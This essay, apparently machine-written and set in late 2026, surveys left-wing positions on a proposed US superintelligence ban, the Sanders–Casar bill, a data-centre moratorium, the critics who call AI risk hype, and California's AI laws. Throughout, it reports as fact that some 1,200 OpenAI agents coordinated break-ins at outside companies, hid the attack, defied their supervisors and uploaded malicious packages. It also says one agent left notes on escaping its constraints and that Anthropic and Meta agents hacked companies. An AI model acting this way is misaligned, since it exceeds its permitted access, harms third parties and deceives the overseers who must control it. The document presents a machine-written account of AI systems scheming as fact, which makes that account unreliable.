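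By September, Sanders's emphasis had shifted. He announced the ban by talking about companies losing control of their own products, and he barely mentioned jobs. His strongest example was the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents. His office quoted messages the agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective", and pointed out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The messages are weak evidence of the agents' goals, since language models learn to write from human text that includes a lot of science fiction. The agents' actions are better evidence. They coordinated an attack and tried to hide it, and Axios reported that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

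### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the data-centre moratorium bill on March 25, 2026, halfway through this change. It covers upgrades as well as new buildings. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium lasts until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, so even a good AI law wouldn't end it automatically.

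The bill's opening findings address both wealth and catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes Musk as the wealthiest person alive, with a fortune of $826.6 billion, and then quotes him saying that robots will replace all jobs and that AI is like "summoning the demon". It next quotes Dario Amodei on entry-level jobs and on humanity receiving "almost unimaginable power". The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws protecting workers and guarding against existential risk. Without such a rule, companies could build their data centres abroad.

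A moratorium on data centre construction is a blunt way to prevent superintelligence. Developers could keep training better models in existing data centres as their methods improved. The moratorium would also stop a hospital group from building a data centre to read X-rays. Its advantage is that inspectors can see a building site from the road, whereas they need expertise and access to find out what a model can do.

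### Why distrust of the owners leads to a ban

When he announced the moratorium, Sanders said that Congress could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy, democracy and the future of humanity, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The arguments about wealth and survival both hold that owners keep most of the profit, while workers bear most of the cost of automation and everyone on Earth bears the risk of superintelligence. If people can't trust the owners to share money, they have even less reason to trust them with a technology that the owners say they may not be able to control.

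This reasoning is incomplete, because the owners would die in a catastrophe too. Greed can explain why an executive lays off thousands of people, but not why he would risk his own life. Competition explains much of the rest. An executive who thinks a rival will build superintelligence anyway may prefer to build it himself. He may also be overconfident, or willing to accept a risk that most people wouldn't take for any amount of money.

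Sanders and Casar also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to honour their own safety commitments. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The criticism is a little harsh, given Anthropic's short delay to its next model, but all three companies are still trying to build stronger systems.

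Distrust of the owners doesn't by itself justify a ban, because the public could take over the technology instead. Sanders has also proposed a version of that, introducing a bill in June 2026 to create a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes the plan as 50 percent public ownership, with a $1,000 dividend for every American.

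But a public owner could also lose control of a superintelligence. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of the one at Chernobyl, a plant owned by the Soviet state. His case for a ban therefore also depends on the belief that no owner could be sure of controlling a system smarter than people. Some people in the industry share this belief. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

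### What the Act would do

Sanders announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives both introduction dates and lists Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among the original House sponsors. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives September 3 as the introduction date, but Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming legislation" that day, and Forkast noted that it had no number, committee or list of cosponsors.

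The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Oversight Committee. Both were still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, they lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Under the Act, a company could not start training a model that would take at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, modify or fine-tune an existing model above that threshold, or release one it had kept in-house. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover much more than the next generation of models. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, though the head of the new department would adjust it every year.

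The pause would last until a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A company would then need the department to approve its plan before starting development, and would need approval again before releasing the model to the public. Inspectors could examine the model in between. If they found it dangerous, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, change it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

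A separate clause of the bill covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, adds evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. It also reports that the ban applies to anyone who owns or funds a forbidden system, which could include investors as well as engineers.

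Decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals working outside any company. Other employees could lose the right to work in AI for ten years. A court could dissolve the company, and the government could seize its assets. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

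The word "recklessly" matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it. Prosecutors might therefore be able to charge an executive who had read the warnings and carried on, but not an engineer whose model turned out to be unexpectedly capable.

### Would the ban cover today's models?

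The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the introduction. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3 covered AI that at least matched people. The September 23 release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The newer summary omits the part about easily modified systems but keeps the clause about disempowering humanity.

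Both summaries leave open whether the standard is the performance of an average adult, a professional or the best expert alive. The table applies both wordings to invented test results for a model in ten fields of mental work.

| Compared with | Fields where the model at least matches people | Fields where it exceeds them | September 3 wording | September 23 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 10 | 9 | Covers it | Covers it |
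| A typical professional in each field | 8 | 4 | Covers it | Doesn't cover it |
| The best expert in each field | 4 | 1 | Arguable | Doesn't cover it |

The change of wording affects the outcome only in the middle row. In the top row, the model counts as a superintelligence either way. A current frontier model such as OpenAI's Astra probably does better than an average adult at most mental work that can be done in writing, so even the narrower wording might forbid it if a court compared it with an average adult. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend this, since pausing training and requiring approvals would make little sense for models that owners had to destroy under the same law.

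Astra is harder to classify when the comparison is with professionals. If it only matches them, as Greg Brockman's remark about AGI might suggest, the September 3 wording would forbid it, while the later wording would leave it under the department's ordinary rules. Congress could remove most of the doubt by naming the comparison group and letting the department publish a list of tests. It would also have to decide how to treat a model that beats every expert at mathematics but can't plan a week's work.

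The older phrase about easy modification was meant to stop a company from training a superintelligence, switching off a few of its abilities and claiming that the result was legal. But users already make models much more capable by connecting them to search engines and other software, and a developer can't foresee every addition. A rule that covered only changes the developer had tested, or reasonably should have tested, might be fairer.

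Testing whether a system could disempower humanity is harder still, because nobody can safely run the full test. Inspectors would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities such as hacking and deception, which is roughly the approach of the precursor clause. Read literally, though, that clause may cover more of today's models than the definition of superintelligence does. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie can deceive humans, and the agents that attacked outside companies in July showed at least two of the forbidden traits. The department would need to decide how much deception or hacking ability is too much. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow, and someone who misjudged this undefined limit could face 20 years in prison.

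### China, enforcement and the power of the state

The sponsors answer the objection about China by calling for a treaty. The Act would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, backed by export controls. The new department would work on these agreements with the State Department. Sanders compares this to the nuclear talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he told the Associated Press.

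The comparison helps him less than he suggests. The Act would begin an American pause before China had agreed to anything, whereas Reagan didn't scrap American missiles first and then invite Gorbachev to do the same. Casar acknowledged to reporters that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. One reply is that a country with a long lead has time to pause and negotiate, and Trump told the United Nations that week that America was leading China "by a lot". If the lead is only a few months, the objection is much stronger. Congress could partly address it by letting the pause expire after a fixed period unless China had joined.

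Enforcement also depends on what inspectors have to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that would limit how much computing power anyone may use for training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Countries would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for, because factories and data centres are much easier to monitor than a program's abilities. The Act takes this approach for the pause, with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but its permanent ban depends on what a system can do.

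A limit on computing power has weaknesses too. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, so the limit has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some kinds of research. That would probably make a ban more effective, but it would also bring the government into university laboratories and perhaps private notebooks. If an open-weight model turned out to be illegal after thousands of people had downloaded it, the department would have little hope of finding every copy.

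Robert Maginnis objected to Humans First's proposal on the grounds that officials could abuse the power to approve models, and this is the most awkward objection for progressives. The president, currently Trump, would appoint the head of the department. An administration that wanted to help the industry could staff the department quickly and write weak rules. If an administration never finished staffing it, the pause would stay in force indefinitely.

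The sponsors' answer is a board of scientific experts to advise the department. The board would make a bad decision more embarrassing for the secretary, but advisers can't usually overrule the secretary they advise. Fixed terms for senior officials would offer more protection. The Act also needs explicit wording to bind the Pentagon. According to the September 23 release, "no person or entity" may build superintelligence, but American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. A ban that left the military free to continue would create an even greater concentration of power than the one Sanders is fighting.

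Some governments object to new AI regulators in general. In early September, all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles that advise countries to rely on existing agencies and laws, Forkast reported. This approach works fairly well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine, but no existing American agency is responsible for preventing superintelligence. Casar points out that other industries aren't allowed to set their own limits based on how much risk they will accept. He has also complained that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

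The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking the issue seriously but still called for "a more measured approach".

The pause would also delay whatever good the next models might do. When Ansari called for a ban after the November elections, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research with AI might save his life. Casar answers this kind of objection by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical programs often need far less computing than the threshold, so researchers could keep developing them. But if the most useful medical tool were a general model above the threshold, patients would have to wait, and some might die. Progressives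 who support the pause have to believe that the danger justifies this possible harm.

### Other progressives

Casar puts more weight on survival than Sanders does. In his statement for the bill's introduction, he warned that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", whether in the wrong hands or acting on its own. He also wants to stop AI from replacing humans in developing new AI. Ansari combines the two themes. The day after Democrats won both chambers, she wrote that a pause, a ban and regulation of an "out of control industry" should top the party's agenda when the new Congress meets. She holds no committee leadership post, so she can't put the bill on the agenda herself.

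Ocasio-Cortez talks mostly about harms that people already suffer. In WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*, she mentions immigration agents who use AI to watch Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. She also refers to "existential harm" to "our society", which could mean damage to democracy as easily as extinction. Her support for the moratorium is therefore weak evidence of her views on superintelligence.

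Ro Khanna, a progressive from California and the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would be useful for a ban, but they would also work under a treaty that let both countries continue development. Ed Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, has introduced narrower bills. One from 2023 would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, and another from 2024 targets algorithms that discriminate in hiring, housing and lending. The first deals with a catastrophe that could happen without superintelligence, and the second with one of the present harms that also worry Ocasio-Cortez.

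Unions mainly treat AI as a bargaining issue. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI and wants limits on electronic monitoring. Hollywood writers won restrictions on the studios' use of AI after their 2023 strike. A union can pursue such demands without taking a position on superintelligence. But the populists' fear that owners will no longer need workers applies most to unions, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. This gives unions a reason to support a ban apart from the risk of extinction.

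The Democratic Socialists of America, the country's largest socialist organisation, wants society to own major industries. That principle fits Sanders's wealth fund better than his ban, because socialists who think the main problem is private profit might want a public laboratory to keep developing superintelligence. Those who also fear losing control of the technology would have to oppose a public laboratory too. Others on the left doubt that superintelligence is coming and suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of it.

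## The left that doubts superintelligence is the real danger

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), think Bernie Sanders has fallen for the AI industry's story. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they watched a panel he had hosted on extinction. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, lamented his "descent into doomerism". All three are AI ethics critics, scholars and activists who prioritise present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. Gage describes this faction as influential, though it spent no money on the 2026 elections.

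People on the left who share these doubts argue that talk of extinction is advertising, that it comes from an ugly intellectual tradition, or that it blames a machine for what capitalism does. These arguments are separate, so a socialist can blame capitalism without caring where the idea of superintelligence came from.

### Doom as advertising

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a jumble of programs, and that companies exaggerate what those programs can do. On this view, warnings of extinction help sales, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

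Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings also distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded DAIR after Google pushed her out, told TIME that imagining a sentient machine helps hide the people behind it, many of them badly paid workers in poor countries. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies corporate power, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies use the promise of human-level AI to brush aside questions about what their products do today.

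Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, applied the critique to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, had backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. Seymour accepts that both men are sincere. He thinks the risk is used to justify building the technology, because people who believe someone worse will build it can tell themselves that they had better build it first.

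David Sacks also says that AI companies profit from fear, but he thinks they want regulation that hurts their competitors, whereas Seymour thinks they want investment. Several large AI stocks fell after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but this is only weak evidence against Seymour's view, because investors were reacting to the proposed slowdown and Anthropic's shares were not among those that fell.

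A company's interest in a claim makes its word weaker evidence, but doesn't make the claim false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. If companies would issue warnings 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the estimate only to about 7 percent. But if researchers were five times as likely to resign in protest when the danger was real, a resignation should raise it to about 21 percent. A sincere researcher can be wrong, but it is a mistake to give a resignation letter only as much weight as a press release.

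The science writer Philip Ball makes a better objection in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complains that journalists assume AI developers must know best and rarely ask where the developers' claims come from. A researcher at Anthropic may know a lot about how models behave and still have no reliable way to estimate the chance of extinction.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on estimates. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, some people on social media called it a marketing stunt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls that ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement got involved. A security failure is unlikely to attract customers who want software they can trust, though a company might still try to make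 one sound impressive.

### Thermostats, parrots and responsibility

Seymour also rejects the theory behind the warnings. Nick Bostrom and others argue that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Seymour replies that a language model has goals only in the way a thermostat does. In his view, engineers see a regular pattern in the model's behavior and call it a goal, but the pattern doesn't cause the behavior and can't produce new goals. He writes that a model has "no interiority, no subjectivity, no active persistence over time". Andreessen agrees with Seymour about very little, but he made much the same argument by comparing AI to a toaster.

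But a program doesn't need an inner life to produce subgoals. A chess program will defend its queen without being told to, because keeping the queen usually helps it win. Breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the same kind of subgoal for OpenAI's agents. Agents can also work for days and save notes. Reuters, which Newton quotes, reported that one OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were linked to the July attack.

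Bender argues that language models cannot, even in principle, learn what words refer to, because they learn from the form of words alone. In a 2021 paper, she, Gebru and two colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* objects that "in principle" makes this a philosophical claim that no improvement in the technology could refute. The claim may be true anyway, but a system can steal a password without understanding the word. On the podcast, Bender described AI agents as text machines that people connect to other software, which leads to "random actions". But the attack in July wasn't random, since about 1,200 agents coordinated it.

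Maréchal worries that talk of a rogue superintelligence can excuse the people who build, sell and profit from AI from responsibility. She points out that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. OpenAI did choose to leave its agents unattended, but people can be responsible for something they no longer control. If a laboratory let a virus escape, the laboratory would be to blame and the virus would still be spreading. Sanders's bill reflects the same view, because it threatens executives with prison.

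### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI might do.

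| What participants rated | Effect of extinction headlines, first study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | Not measured this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Not measured this way | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
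| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The significance tests here correct for the number of hypotheses. The only result suggesting distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, and it disappeared in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

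These experiments measured worry after a single reading, but many critics are more concerned about what governments, newspapers and research funders focus on. Time that a legislator's staff spends on superintelligence is unavailable for work on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats this question as open. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms.

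The limited evidence about institutions gives the critics little support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported. One of its examples is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed laws on present problems such as deepfakes. Bender and Hanna point out that one of the nine Senate AI forums Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 was about doomsday risks. This shows that senators had heard the warnings before Sanders took them up, but the other eight forums were about other subjects.

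Campaigners against superintelligence have their own reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign that wants a ban may therefore draw attention to jobs and chatbots, as Humans First has done.

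The two subjects could still compete for space in a bill. Decca Muldowney, who writes for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, also thinks fear of superintelligence affects whom politicians listen to. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025), she supports several remedies in the Sanders report on jobs, including the 32-hour week, but complains that his staff quoted Musk and Amodei and didn't talk to workers at risk of losing their jobs. Her criticism is reasonable, and Sanders could address it without giving up the ban.

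### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise both the people who want to build superintelligence and those who fear it. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to start improving themselves faster than people can follow. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. Rationalists here are members of an online community that tries to reason better and has worried about AI for twenty years. Longtermists think improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do, because so many people may live in it.

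In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think racism, ableism and similar attitudes have survived in the movement to build AGI. They say this has led to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

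The genealogy has some basis. Julian Huxley, with whom Josh Hawley also begins his account of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that hiring software discriminates. The fear of losing control of machines also has other origins. In 1951, decades before anyone called themselves an effective altruist, Alan Turing suggested that people should expect machines to take control eventually.

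The TESCREAL argument bears more on whether the promised future would be good than on whether the danger is real. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods used to train many AI systems, as saying that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". The remark supports Gebru and Torres because it suggests that some influential researchers place little value on humanity's survival. It is also a reason to worry about extinction, since someone who welcomes a successor species may not try very hard to keep it from replacing us.

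The bundle also groups political opponents together. Andreessen's allies and the effective altruists they despise share some hopes about technology but want opposite laws. An argument that applies equally to both groups can't help a voter decide which of them is right about how fast to develop AI.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build an all-purpose system and work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This advice rules out building a superintelligence but allows most of the specialised medical software that Greg Casar wants to protect. Gebru and Torres are therefore closer to the Sanders–Casar bill than their opinion of "doomers" would suggest.

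### Capital as the runaway machine

Marxists have long described capitalism in roughly the way safety researchers describe a misaligned AI. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that competition forces every company to reinvest profits and cut costs. Owners who stop doing so go out of business, so the system keeps expanding whatever individual owners want. On this view, capital has already escaped human control. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang popularised a related idea in a 2017 essay, arguing that executives who fear a machine pursuing one goal at any cost are describing their own companies.

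Nick Land's "techno-capital machine" is a similar picture, except that Andreessen admires it. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, gives a version that doesn't rely on Marx. He thinks AI could irreversibly change liberal democracy even if it works as intended, by amplifying trends such as the concentration of capital. Like the populists' fear of technofeudalism, his argument doesn't depend on anyone losing control of AI.

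An account from inside the industry gives some support to the Marxist explanation. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, said developers who believe their technology could cause extinction keep working because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible rivals.

But if competition can push companies to do what their own leaders consider dangerous, it can also push them to build a machine that nobody can control. The Marxist argument explains why companies might build superintelligence carelessly, but it gives no reason to think the machine would be safe. Garrison Lovely combined the two concerns in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a Jacobin cover story for which he spent five months on the debate over extinction and the economic forces behind AI.

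Ending capitalism might not end the race either, because governments compete for power as well as profit. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A socialist country that feared a rival's superintelligence could make a similar decision.

### Full automation under common ownership

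Another part of the left wants machines to do as much work as possible. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone and an end to the belief that people must earn their living. The British journalist Aaron Bastani goes further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), arguing that technology could abolish scarcity. Transformer quotes his earlier demand for "a 10- or 12-hour working week" with guaranteed housing, education and healthcare.

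These writers share Andreessen's hopes for abundance but want the public to own the machines. A superintelligence that obeyed a democratic government might advance their goals more than anything before it. Their argument, like his, depends on the machine remaining a tool, which common ownership would not guarantee.

If companies automate everything before the public owns a share, workers will have lost the power to strike by the time they ask for common ownership. Someone who wants Bastani's future therefore has a reason to slow automation down until the public has secured its share. Governments could still tax the owners, but they would have to overcome opposition from people richer and less dependent on everyone else than any employer today.

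### After the break-ins of 2026

Until 2026, many left-wing magazines treated AI as little more than autocomplete. Transformer collected examples from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. In autumn 2025, n+1 said that AI progress was already slowing and predicted that it would stall and the AI bubble would burst. Progress did not stall, and although AI shares could still crash, that wouldn't make existing models less capable.

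The Nation published a very different article on September 14, 2026. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle (2026) wants aggressive regulation and compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents hacked four companies, and Meta had disclosed one case. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a widely used software library. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

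Jacobin published Seymour's article two days later and a reply by Leigh Phillips the day after that. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Phillips grants that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there was a wolf. He adds that many of the people calling for precautions don't sell AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to banks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has turned its attention to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips thinks someone can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still conclude that advanced AI is much more dangerous than the critics of hype admit.

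He also quotes Nathan Robinson, the publisher of a left-wing American magazine, who asked how AI could kill everyone and whether a robot would have to set up a secret laboratory. Seymour's own summary of the theory includes an answer: an AI with money could hire people. Robinson is right to ask for the steps, and nobody has shown that today's systems could carry out such a plan. But the July break-ins make the early steps, such as escaping a test environment and hiding the evidence, easier to believe.

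Sanders is the clearest example of someone on the left changing emphasis. A magazine can publish a new opinion without abandoning its old one. After Coxon's resignation, Seymour told his followers that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit". Bender rejects the word "denialism". In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), written six months before the break-ins, she says that she and her allies reject the industry's premises and want data and labour laws that restrain the companies.

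Many organisers still put other issues first. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of Make the Road Action, which organises working-class and immigrant voters, write in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that the voters they met worried about electricity bills, jobs and the use of surveillance technology in immigration enforcement. Llerena and Oshiro want a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies. They don't mention extinction, but they want Democrats to question AI executives before Congress about "safety breaches".

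## The Democratic mainstream

Most leading Democrats want frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, let outsiders test and audit their models, and report accidents. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals for the next Congress. Companies that met these requirements could keep building more capable systems, so these Democrats stop well short of the ban that Bernie Sanders wants. Unlike Emily Bender, though, they don't dismiss the danger.

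The mainstream Democratic position rests partly on faith in expert agencies. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the safety standards. Both plans assume that specialists can tell whether a model is safe.

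Economic interests also shape Democrats' positions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and the state depends heavily on income tax from high earners in technology. Democrats elsewhere would like a share of the industry. In February 2026, Maryland governor Wes Moore presented AI mainly as an economic opportunity and said his technology strategy had helped attract $10 billion in private investment, according to The Retriever's *State of the State Address* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become Speaker of the House, said in April that his party wanted both to support "innovation excellence" and to have guardrails.

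### Newsom's 2024 veto

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, first had to choose between these aims in 2024, when the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

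OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Anthropic won some amendments and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, who represents San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it judged models by their size and not by whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports that he also wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" and worried that the bill would curtail innovation.

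The point about settings makes sense for a program that diagnoses patients or screens job applicants, because the harm depends on how people use it. It makes less sense for loss of control, which can happen before anyone puts a model to use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test in July 2026. Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but that is a reason to regulate dangerous small models as well as the largest ones.

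### Disclosure first, then auditors

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and recommended basing policy on evidence. According to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*, the experts avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, but thought some behaviour already seen in models might foreshadow a loss of control.

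In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. But the law doesn't require an audit or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

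Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Software & Information Industry Association opposed it, and its vice president Paul Lekas said the bill could stifle development "without adequately improving safety". Newsom said the law would protect the public and let the industry thrive. It applies above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, so he seems to have objected less to the threshold than to the duties SB 1047 attached to it.

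On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets out how the state will approve independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone whose financial or business interests would impair their objectivity from conducting an audit required for compliance with state law. That restriction partly answers conservatives who suspect that auditors would be friends of Anthropic. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The main incentive to hire one is that an audit may reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm.

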